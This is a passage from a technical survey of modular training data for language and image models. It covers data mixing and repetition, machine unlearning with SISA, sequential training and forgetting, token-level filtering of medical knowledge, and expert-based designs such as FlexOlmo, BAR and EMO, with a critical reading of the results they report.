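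Another option is to broaden the scarce source. In a separate experiment, Sedova's team compared training on the highest-quality 1% of a web corpus with training on the top 10%. The smaller set did worse in long runs because the model had to repeat it so often. By 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the smaller set and 2.33 with the larger one.

### Mixing in early or saving for fine-tuning

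Many developers use a small specialist dataset only for fine-tuning. They could also mix it into pretraining, sometimes repeating it up to 50 times, and then fine-tune on it as usual. Researchers compared the two approaches on chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, using about 300 million tokens of each and a model with a billion parameters. When specialist data made up 5% of a 200-billion-token pretraining run, it was repeated for about 33 epochs.

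Early mixing gave a lower loss after fine-tuning in all three domains, by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. The models also forgot less of their general knowledge. When fine-tuned on only the specialist data, the models began to overfit after about five epochs, although many more epochs had not caused overfitting when most of the training text was general. This again suggests that how much repetition is tolerable depends heavily on what else the model is learning.

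Early mixing worked less well for very small datasets. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, its benefit shrank in longer runs, and it could end up hurting performance. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better, at a 1% share that amounted to about seven epochs. The same approach repeated the 3-million-token set about 67 times, and the model still overfitted.

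Fine-tuning doesn't always overfit so early. In every domain tested in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could be trained on the target data for 64 epochs without overfitting. The paper also found that introducing target data early reduced forgetting, as did mixing general text back in during fine-tuning. The case for early mixing therefore doesn't depend on fine-tuning overfitting after a fixed number of epochs.

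### Marin's working compromise

Few developers could run separate experiments for every small source. Marin, an open language-model project, built the 152-dataset collection that Held describes, starting with 25.25 trillion tokens. The datasets' sizes span nearly eight orders of magnitude, so equal shares would repeat the smallest ones far too many times, while shares proportional to size would give them almost no weight.

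Marin's team pools the sources and then regroups the documents. A program first removes duplicates, which make up about 8% of the tokens, and documents that share a run of 13 words with a benchmark. Other programs assign each remaining document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, giving 200 groups. The quality thresholds differ between prose, code and mathematics.

The team then trained just over 1,000 small models with different weights for these groups. They fitted a regression that estimates benchmark performance from the weights, and used it to guide the final mixture. They used about five runs per group, while Shukor and colleagues found two or three per domain sufficient for six to eight domains.

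An average group contains more than 100 billion tokens, so most groups need much less repetition than a typical small dataset would. A good document from a tiny source can also share a group, and therefore a sampling rate, with similar documents from a huge one. But a small dataset no longer has its own weight. A developer can still leave it out of the next training run, but can't easily emphasise it or tell how much it contributed. The weights also depend on the choice of benchmarks, and a topic that none of them covers could lose most of its share without lowering the predicted score.

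## What happens when datasets are added, replaced or removed over time?

A developer who keeps datasets separate can change the collection at any time, but this doesn't change a model already trained on it. Adding a dataset means more training, which may damage older skills. Removing a dataset's influence exactly means retraining at least part of the model, and replacing a dataset means doing both. The evidence on adding is mixed. A small image model learned thirty datasets in sequence with little loss, while a translation model got worse at general text as its developers trained it on more Bible verses. Excluding a domain before training works well if the filter also catches traces of that domain in other sources.

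### Why deleting the files is not enough

Every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that once a model has trained on an example, all its later updates depend on that example to some degree. Nobody has an efficient way to calculate how much one example contributed to the final weights, so nobody can subtract its contribution. Comparing weights doesn't help, because training is partly random and two runs on the same data produce different models.

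Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define removal by comparing distributions of models. Training on all the data and then removing some of it has to produce the same distribution of models as never training on that part at all. Retraining from scratch meets this definition. Their own method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), is designed to meet it at a lower cost:

1. Split the training data into separate parts, called shards.
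2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Feed each model its shard in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To classify a new input, let all the models vote.
5. To remove an example, go back to the copy saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

With 20 shards, removing one example costs at most a twentieth of full retraining. The saving shrinks quickly when many requests arrive together. If $K$ requests fall at random on $S$ shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

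$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

The table compares this formula with the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues report for 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Dataset | Requests | Expected shards to retrain | Speed-up from shards alone | Reported speed-up, with slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs) | 4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 8.01 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.63 |
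| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 1.36 |

The number of requests seems to explain most of the difference in speed, and slicing probably explains the rest. Accuracy falls more on the harder datasets, because each model sees only a twentieth of the data. It fell by less than 2 percentage points on Purchase and SVHN. On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained network cut that drop to about 2 points, but SISA can't remove anything the network learned in pretraining.

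Removing a whole dataset can require much more retraining than removing a few examples. If a developer has spread the 4,080 images of Meta-Album's Flowers dataset over 20 random shards, every shard contains some of them, and removing them with SISA means retraining nearly everything. It would be better to put the whole dataset in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea, grouping data by how likely people were to ask for its removal, and found that this reduced the expected retraining time further. The most extreme version is to train a separate model on each dataset.

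SISA suits small models better than large ones. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) judges it impractical for large language models because the developer has to store many models and saved copies, and run every shard's model to answer one question. More shards also make the individual models weaker and less alike. Using fewer shards avoids some of these problems but increases the compute needed for each removal, and *SoK* (2026) concludes that this trade-off limits SISA as models and datasets grow. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining takes too much compute for models with billions of parameters.

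Many researchers therefore settle for approximate removal, which adjusts the trained weights directly. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-100, a small standard dataset, took 701 seconds, while the paper's approximate method took 60. These timings are rough because several jobs shared the same chip. Unlike retraining from scratch, approximate removal can't guarantee that the removed data no longer influences the model.

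### Thirty datasets, one after another

Braccaioli and colleagues tested sequential training with GEOM-S, a version of GEOM that trains on Meta-Album's thirty datasets one at a time, for 20 epochs each, and never returns to earlier data. An epoch here is 500 training steps rather than a full pass through the data, so each dataset gets 10,000 steps. They reserved about a fifth of each dataset's classes for testing, so the scores measure performance on new classes from familiar datasets and don't directly measure performance on unseen domains.

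After training on the datasets in Meta-Album's own domain order, GEOM-S averaged 67.4%, compared with 70.9% for a version that had access to all the data throughout. Most of the gap comes from the printed characters, on which GEOM-S scored 39.0% and the comparison model 63.9%. On the other 27 datasets, GEOM-S averaged 70.6% and the comparison model 71.6%. At the end, GEOM-S still scored 94.2% on the large animals, which came first in the sequence, while the comparison model scored 95.9%.

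The team also tried giving each dataset training time in proportion to its size. This raised the overall average to 69.3%, which they count as an improvement. But the whole gain came from the printed characters, which took up more than half of the training time. The average on the other 27 datasets fell to 69.6%.

### Measuring what later training does to earlier skills

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier datasets between the moment the model finished training on each and the end of the sequence. If $R_{b,a}$ is the accuracy on dataset $a$ after training up to dataset $b$, then for $A$ datasets

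$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{A-1}\sum_{a=1}^{A-1}\left(R_{A,a}-R_{a,a}\right)$$

Suppose a model trains on three datasets in sequence. Its accuracy on the first is 60% just after training on it and 66% at the end, while its accuracy on the second falls from 70% to 68%. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, +6 and −2, which is +2. It can therefore be positive even when accuracy falls on some of the datasets.

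Braccaioli and colleagues calculated it after each new domain, using one test dataset per domain. It was +0.45 after small animals, −1.90 after plants, −1.15 after plant diseases and −4.57 after microscopy. It then rose to +1.37 after remote sensing, +0.92 after vehicles, +4.19 after manufacturing and +4.78 after human actions, before falling to +3.80 after printed characters. The team concludes that the model forgets while its internal representations are still poor, and that later domains help it with earlier ones.

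The rise may instead reflect how little GEOM had trained at first. GEOM learns one general skill across all the datasets, and 10,000 steps are only a thirtieth of its usual training, so its accuracy just after an early dataset was probably well below what it could have reached. More training on almost any images might then have raised that accuracy, even if the model also forgot some details of the dataset. A stricter test would train on each dataset until accuracy stopped improving, but Braccaioli and colleagues chose not to do this, partly because of the cost.

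### Does the order matter?

The team also tried several other orders. To rank datasets by difficulty, they trained a small classifier on the pretrained extractor's features and counted a dataset as easy if the classifier scored well. They based three more orders on the distances between datasets. The table gives unweighted averages of the published scores. Every sequential run uses 10,000 steps per dataset.

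| Order of datasets | All thirty | Without printed characters |
|---|---|---|
| Domain by domain | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| Easy to hard | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Hard to easy | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| Most similar dataset next | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Least similar dataset next | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Alternating similar and dissimilar | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| All data available throughout | 70.9 | 71.6 |

When printed characters are excluded, training from hard to easy even beats the model trained on all the data. More than half of that model's training tasks came from printed characters, compared with a tenth in the sequential runs, so it isn't a fair upper bound, though Braccaioli and colleagues treat it as one.

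The paper suggests that hard-to-easy training succeeds because difficult data early on makes the model explore more widely and overfit less. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, may be a simpler explanation. The paper describes a schedule for runs of 300,000 steps in which the learning rate rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve. Thirty datasets at 10,000 steps each also total 300,000 steps. If one such curve covered the whole sequence and ended at zero, the model trained on the last three datasets at less than 3% of the peak rate.

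That would explain why the printed characters did worst in the domain order, where they came last. It would also be a reason to put hard datasets early, when the steps are large. The model would forget less of the early datasets, since the later ones could hardly change the weights. The paper doesn't mention restarting the schedule for each dataset, but if the team did so, this explanation fails.

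### What the frozen extractor protects

GEOM-S also had the same frozen feature extractor as the other versions, so new datasets could change how the transformer used the features but not the features themselves. In the side experiment, the extractor was trained from scratch, so new datasets could change the features too. The difference is visible on one texture dataset, because it came first in the easy-to-hard order and last in the hard-to-easy order.

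| Feature extractor | Texture dataset trained first | Texture dataset trained last |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and frozen | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Trained from scratch with the rest | 35.5% | 87.3% |

With the frozen extractor, training on 29 other datasets afterwards made little difference to the score. When the extractor was not frozen, the score was 52 points lower if the dataset came first. Poor learning at the start, when the extractor's weights were still close to random, may explain some of that gap. But heavy forgetting could produce the same gap, and the team does not report backward transfer for these runs.

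None of the experiments tests replacing or removing a dataset after a model has been trained. Braccaioli and colleagues write that a developer can replace or exclude datasets "without disrupting the overall training pipeline". This is true of the pipeline, but changing the datasets does not change a model already trained on them. Their leave-one-domain-out runs show how a model performs without a given domain, but each of those models needed its own full training run.

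Sequential training could reduce the retraining needed to remove a dataset, because saved copies of the model work like SISA's slices. If a developer saved GEOM-S after every dataset, they could remove one by going back to the copy before it and retraining on the later datasets. For a dataset at a random position, that is about half the work of starting again. Removing the last dataset would take no retraining, so it would make sense to put a dataset with doubtful permissions at the end, though that might conflict with the order that gives the best accuracy.

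### When new data does harm

A model that already performs well has more performance to lose when it is trained on new data. In *EnSiTa*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026) assembled curated translation datasets for English, Sinhala and Tamil, including film subtitles, health, news and literature. More than 110 translators worked for three years to produce over 200,000 sentence pairs for training. The team also used existing sets of Bible verses and government documents. They then fine-tuned several models on one domain at a time and tested each on the others.

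One of the models was NLLB-600M, which already translated between these languages fairly well. The team scored translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how closely their characters and words match a human translation. Increasing the Bible data from 1,000 to 25,000 pairs lowered the score on FLORES+, a general test set, by 7.2 points. The same increase in government documents lowered it by 2.1 points, while news, subtitles, Wikipedia and general web text raised it by 0.1 to 0.8. Across eight domains, the loss was usually larger when a domain's text was less like the others (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71).

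The extra data did help within its own domain. On average, the first 1,000 pairs raised NLLB-600M's score there by 4.6 points, and increasing the number to 25,000 added another 3.9. A developer who adds an unusual domain to a finished model might therefore want to stop early, keeping more than half the benefit and avoiding most of the damage elsewhere.

By contrast, Gemma-1B, a small general-purpose language model that could barely translate at first, improved by between 2.5 and 22.5 points on FLORES+ with more data from any single domain, including the Bible. Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that forgetting affects models that are already competent, while a model still learning to translate gains from any parallel text. Larger models may also forget less. Under the same light fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's TranslateGemma lost about 3 points on FLORES+, and the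 12-billion-parameter version lost none.

GEOM-S looks more like Gemma-1B than NLLB-600M, because it was still learning its basic task for much of the sequence. Its positive backward transfer is therefore weak evidence about how adding one more dataset would affect a fully trained model.

### Why late additions teach less

Even without forgetting, a heavily trained model gets less out of new data. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on web text and then continued with computer code or mathematics. Over more than 450 runs, including some that enlarged the model instead of changing the data, this formula gave the best fit for the loss on the second-stage data:

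$$\text{loss} = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-(\alpha_2-\alpha_3\ln D_1)} + E$$

$D_1$ is the number of tokens in the first stage, $D_2$ is the number in the second, and the other letters are positive constants. The exponent of $D_2$ determines how quickly new data lowers the loss, and it shrinks as $D_1$ grows. Suppose the exponent is 0.10 for a lightly trained model and 0.05 for a heavily trained one. Ten times as much code would then cut the reducible part of the loss (everything above $E$) by 21% in the lightly trained model and by 11% in the heavily trained one.

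Dropping the link between the two stages from the formula increased its prediction errors by a third for code and four fifths for mathematics. The pattern also held when a quarter of the second-stage data was old web text, which is commonly included to reduce forgetting.

Long pretraining can still be worthwhile, because the heavily trained model starts the second stage with a lower loss, and the formula predicts that a less trained model would overtake it only after a great deal of new data. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in runs that enlarged a model, but didn't clearly observe it. In their longest runs, random variation was as large as the difference they were trying to measure. The saturation is another reason to mix specialist text into pretraining early.

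### Leaving a domain out from the start

A developer who knows in advance that a domain is unwanted can filter it out of the training data instead of having to remove it later. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show the latter.

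Most filters accept or reject whole documents, but Rathi and Radford's filter works on single tokens, because useful fragments turn up in documents on unrelated topics. For example, one article in their data about growing vegetables in water mentions illness from *E. coli* and salmonella. They used the internal features of an existing language model to mark medical tokens in sample documents, then trained a small classifier to find such tokens in the full corpus, a set of educational web pages. In one version of the method, the new model receives the medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. The stricter version replaces them with a placeholder.

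A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the stricter version of token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The unfiltered model answered everyday health questions correctly 10 times as often as the token-filtered model according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times as often according to a chart caption.

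Outside medicine, scores on biology questions fell slightly, and scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't change noticeably. At equal loss on medical text, token filtering always left the model better at biology than document filtering did. A stricter threshold removed more medical ability but also made the models worse at everything else.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The exact figure of 7,000 should be treated with some caution, because it seems to require extending the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest of them. At the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters, the largest model needs only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The trend may also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few fragments that a filter misses, or from documents that a user includes in the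 prompt.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 matters most for a modular collection. Dropping a dataset labelled "medicine" is closer to document filtering than to token filtering, because medical passages remain in news, textbooks and general web pages. Keeping datasets separate makes it easy to leave out a source, but removing a whole domain also requires searching the remaining sources.

These models were trained on plenty of biology, chemistry and general science, yet they answered medical exam questions little better than chance. Broad training on neighbouring subjects didn't make up for the missing one. This is a harsh test of generalisation, though, because the exams require facts that nobody could work out from other subjects.

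Filtering data before training is also harder to undo than approximate removal afterwards. Rathi and Radford took a normally trained model, suppressed its medical knowledge with RMU, a leading unlearning method, and then fine-tuned it on medical text until it matched an unfiltered model again. A model trained with the stricter token filter needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to reach that point, and one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much. A developer can still restore the domain later by further training, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient for the developer but expensive for an attacker.

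## Can each dataset have its own part of the model?

If each dataset has its own parameters, a developer can remove a dataset with little retraining. FlexOlmo, a language model from 2025, comes close to this. A dataset can be removed without retraining by deleting the expert trained on it, and in a small comparison the assembled model did about as well as a model trained on all the datasets together with the same compute. But every expert depends on a shared model trained on a trillion tokens of web text, and deleting an expert leaves that shared model unchanged. There is less evidence on how well modular models perform on unseen domains, and most of it comes from one 2022 study.

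### Why ordinary experts don't match datasets

In each layer of a transformer, tokens first draw on one another, a step called attention, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feedforward networks as its experts, and the router picks a few of them for each token. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer's output is

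$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it, and $k$ is the number of experts that run. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained models with 128 experts in each layer and 14 billion parameters in total. Each token uses 8 experts per layer and about 1 billion parameters.

Developers usually choose this design to save compute, and they train the experts and the router together on mixed data. This training doesn't tie experts to particular data sources, and load balancing can even discourage such a link. Load balancing adds a term to the loss that penalises the router for using some experts more than others, because an expert that the router never selects learns nothing. Training programs often calculate this term over a few documents at a time, which pushes the router to spread each document's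 tokens across many experts.

Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by which experts a standard model used for them, and found that the groups were kinds of word, such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. Medical articles and sports reports both contain these kinds of word, so both need most of the experts. When the team kept only the 32 experts most relevant to a subject, the standard model's scores on exam questions about that subject fell by more than 10 points.

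### From separate models to one model

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained a complete language model for each domain. They began with a "seed" model trained on varied text, copied it once per domain, and trained each copy on its own domain with no contact between the copies. To predict the next word of a text from an unknown source, they run all the models and average their predictions:

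$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text}) = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(\text{next}\mid\text{text}), \qquad w_j = \frac{\pi_j\,p_j(\text{text})}{\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i(\text{text})}$$

Model $j$ starts with weight $\pi_j$, and its current weight $w_j$ is large if it gave a high probability to the text so far. Suppose a legal model and a code model start with equal weights, and the legal model gives the text so far nine times the probability that the code model does. Their weights are then 90% and 10%. If the legal model gives the word "plaintiff" a 5% chance of coming next and the code model gives it 0.1%, the combined probability is about 4.5%.

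Running every model takes a lot of compute, so the team also tried averaging the models' parameters into a single model. An equal average did worse than a jointly trained model. An average weighted by relevance to the target domain did better, except with the smallest models on unseen domains. Averaging failed completely if the models had not started from a shared seed. A 2023 follow-up replaced the hand-labelled domains with clusters found by a program, according to *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), which itself trains experts for different languages.

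Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, joined the separate models into one mixture-of-experts model. They made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B and trained one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then used the feedforward networks of the three copies and the original as experts, averaged all the other weights, and added a router. They then trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

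The combined model averaged 47.9 on a range of benchmarks. The original model scored 40.7, a Branch-Train-Merge ensemble of the same four models scored 43.4, and an ordinary model that continued training on all the same data scored 44.5. But a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly from the same starting point, with slightly more compute, scored 47.3. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having experts rather than from training them separately.

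The joint training at the end is a drawback for anyone who wants modular data, because it requires all the datasets in one place and mixes their influence in the shared weights. After it, the experts' names also didn't reliably match what they were used for. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert heavily and the code expert almost never. With load balancing, the code expert was used most for both code and mathematics.

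### FlexOlmo, step by step

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need for joint training on everyone's data. They had in mind organisations such as hospitals and banks, which hold useful text but can't share it. The method works as follows:

1. The developer trains a public model. FlexOlmo's has 7 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens of filtered web text.
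2. Each data owner takes a copy and gives every layer two experts, both identical to the public model's feedforward network.
3. The owner freezes one of the two experts and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on their own data for 50 billion tokens.
4. The owner also trains a router entry for the new expert, a list of numbers $r_i$. The expert's score for a token is the product $r_i \cdot x$. The entry starts as the average of 1,000 of the owner's documents, after a separate program has turned each into a list of numbers. The public expert's entry, $r_{\text{pub}}$, never changes.
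5. The developer collects the new experts and router entries and places them next to the public ones. The data stay with their owners.
6. For each token, the router in the finished model runs the four experts with the highest scores.

The team trains each new expert alongside the same frozen public model, which makes the experts compatible with one another. When the team trained them without this coordination, the assembled model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

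The owners train their router entries separately, so nothing in training compares the mathematics expert with the code expert. An entry that only has to distinguish mathematics from general web text might also give code a high score. The team therefore adds a negative number $b_i$, called a bias, to each new expert's score. The new expert beats the public one only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

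If a token scores 2.3 with the mathematics expert and 2.0 with the public expert, a bias of −0.5 lowers the first score to 1.8, so the token goes to the public expert. The mathematics expert then specialises in tokens that clearly belong to its domain. Leaving out the bias lowered the average score by 0.9 points.

In an optional last stage, the developer tunes the router entries on public documents that resemble each private dataset. A small classifier trained on the private data finds these documents. This tuning raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

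### How much the experts add

The full model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The team tested it on 31 tasks. The table shows the tasks that most closely match a single dataset and the average over all task groups.

| Test | Public model | Matching expert alone | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
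| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Average of all groups | 42.4 | 41.8 (best single expert) | 52.4 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but FlexOlmo's average score of 52.4 is only 24% higher than the public model's 42.4. The 41% figure may come from a different way of averaging. About half of the improvement comes from mathematics and code, where the public model could do very little. FlexOlmo also scored 10.1% higher than a Branch-Train-Merge ensemble, the best earlier way of combining separate models, but it trails its own specialists by 4 to 5 points in mathematics, code and poetry.

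The team compared joint training with a smaller version of FlexOlmo, which had four experts (public text, mathematics, educational text and code) and averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks. A standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Joint training uses about twice as much compute per token, so the equal-compute run covered only half the text. With only 100 questions per task, FlexOlmo's 1.5-point lead in that comparison could be partly chance. Keeping the datasets apart seems to do little harm when compute is scarce, but to lower the average by nearly four points when a developer has enough compute to train jointly on everything.

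The assembled model also takes more computation to run. The full version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

These datasets are large. The smallest, Reddit, has 9.9 billion tokens, and the creative-writing set has 202 billion. Programs did most of the selecting, and the datasets weren't checked by hand. The team chose Reddit forums by searching with queries adapted from MMLU's test questions, then had a language model rewrite the posts as academic questions. The full model's MMLU score is therefore a poor test of generalisation, though it was only half a point higher than that of the version without Reddit.

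Owners who share an expert may still reveal some of their data. The team prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and generated ten continuations of each. FlexOlmo's continuations nearly matched the originals for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone and 0.1% for a public model not trained on any of that set. The team recommends training methods that formally limit such leaks when the data is sensitive.

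### What deleting an expert removes

To drop a dataset from FlexOlmo, the developer deletes its expert and its router entry. If the developer skipped the optional router tuning, the remaining weights are exactly what they would have been without that dataset. This meets Bourtoule and colleagues' strict definition of removal and requires no retraining. If the developer tuned the router, the tuning adjusted the other entries together with the deleted one, so that short stage would have to be repeated.

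Shi, Bhagia and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert. The score for writing news fell, and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But the public model alone scores 76.0 on the news test, only 1.7 points less than the news expert alone, so deletion can't remove much of this skill. A classifier had separated the news articles from the web corpus that also supplied the public data. Any articles it missed stayed in the public data, as did passages that other web pages had quoted or copied.

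Li, Gururangan and colleagues measured how much the effect of deleting an expert depends on the shared seed model. They trained seed models on different data, then deleted the expert for each of eight training domains in turn and measured perplexity on that domain. The figures are averages over the eight domains, and higher perplexity after deletion means the model retains less of the domain.

| Seed model's training data | All experts present | Matching expert deleted |
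|---|---|---|
| All eight domains | 17.2 | 26.6 |
| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 29.6 |
| C4 (web pages) | 17.9 | 29.7 |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 18.4 | 31.1 |
| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 32.8 |

Deletion had the least effect when the seed model had trained on the same domains. Some of the difference between rows comes from the seed models' overall quality. The remaining experts may also have learned similar text from their own domains.

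The paper's guarantee that deleting an expert removes its data also does not hold in a larger experiment, where the team added 64 domains in four batches and started each new expert from an average of earlier ones. Deleting an expert from the first batch would leave its influence in every later expert that started partly from its weights. FlexOlmo avoids this because all its experts start from the public model.

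To remove a newspaper's articles completely, the developer would therefore have to delete the news expert, find the copies in the public data, retrain the public model without them, and ask every owner to retrain their expert beside the new anchor. Checking whole documents would probably miss some passages, as it did in Rathi and Radford's medical filtering.

### Adding and replacing experts after pretraining

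After pretraining, models usually go through post-training, in which developers fine-tune them on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They took a 7-billion-parameter model that was already post-trained and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The safety expert learns to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

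Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, did not work for BAR. A tool-use expert trained this way scored 20.3 on its own test, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a tool call. Unfreezing the embedding and output layers raised its score to 46.4. In reinforcement learning, the mathematics expert made no progress until the attention layers were unfrozen as well. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage and averages the experts' versions of those layers when it combines them. It then trains the router on 5% of the fine-tuning examples.

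| Method | Average over seven skills |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 |
| Averaging separate models, with extra pretraining on each domain | 6.5 |
| Averaging separate models, without it | 36.9 |
| Continuing to train one model on the new domains in turn | 45.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 |
| Repeating post-training on all domains together | 47.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| Repeating the late pretraining and post-training on all domains together | 50.5 |

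Joint training still performs best, but a developer has to repeat it for every change. If $k$ domains arrive one at a time, retraining on everything each time means processing 1 domain, then 2, and so on, for a total of $k(k+1)/2$. With BAR the total is $k$, plus a short router stage after each addition. For ten domains, the totals are 55 with full retraining and 10 with BAR, not counting the router stages.

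BAR also directly tests replacing a dataset, by swapping an expert trained on older code data for one trained on newer data with reinforcement learning added. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other skill's score changed by more than 2 points. Upgrading the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2, again with little effect on other skills.

Adding more experts lowered the mathematics score only slightly, from 57.9 with one new expert to 56.2 with all four. But the paper's claim of "no degradation to existing domains" doesn't hold for conversation, where the score fell from 48.9 in the starting model to 38.7 in the finished one. Repeating post-training on all domains also lowered the conversation score, but only to 43.9.

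Unfreezing the shared layers makes a dataset harder to remove. The averaged attention layers contain some of what the model learned from mathematics and code, so deleting an expert from the finished model leaves traces of its data. A developer who saved the separate versions could remove the dataset exactly, with little compute, by averaging the remaining versions again and retraining the router.

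BAR performs well only if most of its experts run for every token. It averages 49.1 with all five running, including the original model's, and 48.2 with four. With three, the average drops to 36.8 and the mathematics score falls from 55.1 to 19.5. These tests reduce compute but still let the router choose from all five experts, so they don't show what happens when a developer deletes one. FlexOlmo's score on MMLU stopped improving once four of its eight experts were running.

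### Letting domain groups form without labels

FlexOlmo and BAR need someone to decide in advance what counts as a domain. EMO, the model of Wang, Bhagia and Min, uses only the boundaries between documents, because the words of one document usually share a subject. During training, the router averages its probabilities $p_t$ over all $T$ tokens of a document and picks the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

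$$\text{pool} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

All tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool of $d$ experts. $d$ varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. The team also calculates load balancing over many more documents at once, so the router can use all the experts equally across the whole collection without spreading each document's tokens across all of them.

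With this rule, tokens fell into groups such as health, film and music reviews, and US politics. The full model did about as well as a standard one trained on the same trillion tokens, although it scored slightly lower on four of five sets of tests. To see whether part of the model was enough for one subject, the team used a few sample questions to find the most relevant experts, deleted the others and tested the remaining model.

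| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 6.9 |

EMO loses about 3 points on MMLU when it keeps only 16 of its 128 experts, while the standard model loses about 15. The averages leave out a catch-all category called "other", where the method worked poorly. In a smaller experiment, sets of 8 or 32 experts did worse on that category than models of the same size trained from scratch. This fits the idea that each group of experts has narrow skills, and it means a small group is a bad choice when the subject is broad or unknown.

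EMO's modules specialise in subjects, and a developer can't delete a particular dataset from the model because any expert may have learned from any source and the attention layers learned from all of them. The experiments test keeping the useful experts rather than deleting the unwanted ones. If a developer deleted the health experts, the others might still answer many medical questions. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts for purposes such as child safety but don't test this.

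They did try updating one group of 32 experts by taking it out, fine-tuning it and putting it back. The full model improved, though it didn't do as well as the 32 fine-tuned experts on their own.

### Domains that no expert trained on

*Branch-Train-Merge* has the only direct test of this. Li, Gururangan and colleagues trained experts on eight domains, including web text and US court opinions, and tested the ensemble on eight others, including code from GitHub and research papers about COVID-19. The table gives the average perplexity on the unseen domains. All four methods used the same number of training steps.

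| Parameters per model | One jointly trained model | Ensemble trained on random splits | Domain experts without a shared seed | Domain experts with a shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.2 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| 350 million | 20.8 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| 750 million | 19.3 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 18.4 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 16.3 |

Domain experts with a shared seed did best at every size. An ensemble has eight times as many parameters as the jointly trained model, but the extra parameters alone don't explain the result. Eight models trained on random splits of the same data did worse than the joint model, so dividing the data by domain evidently matters.

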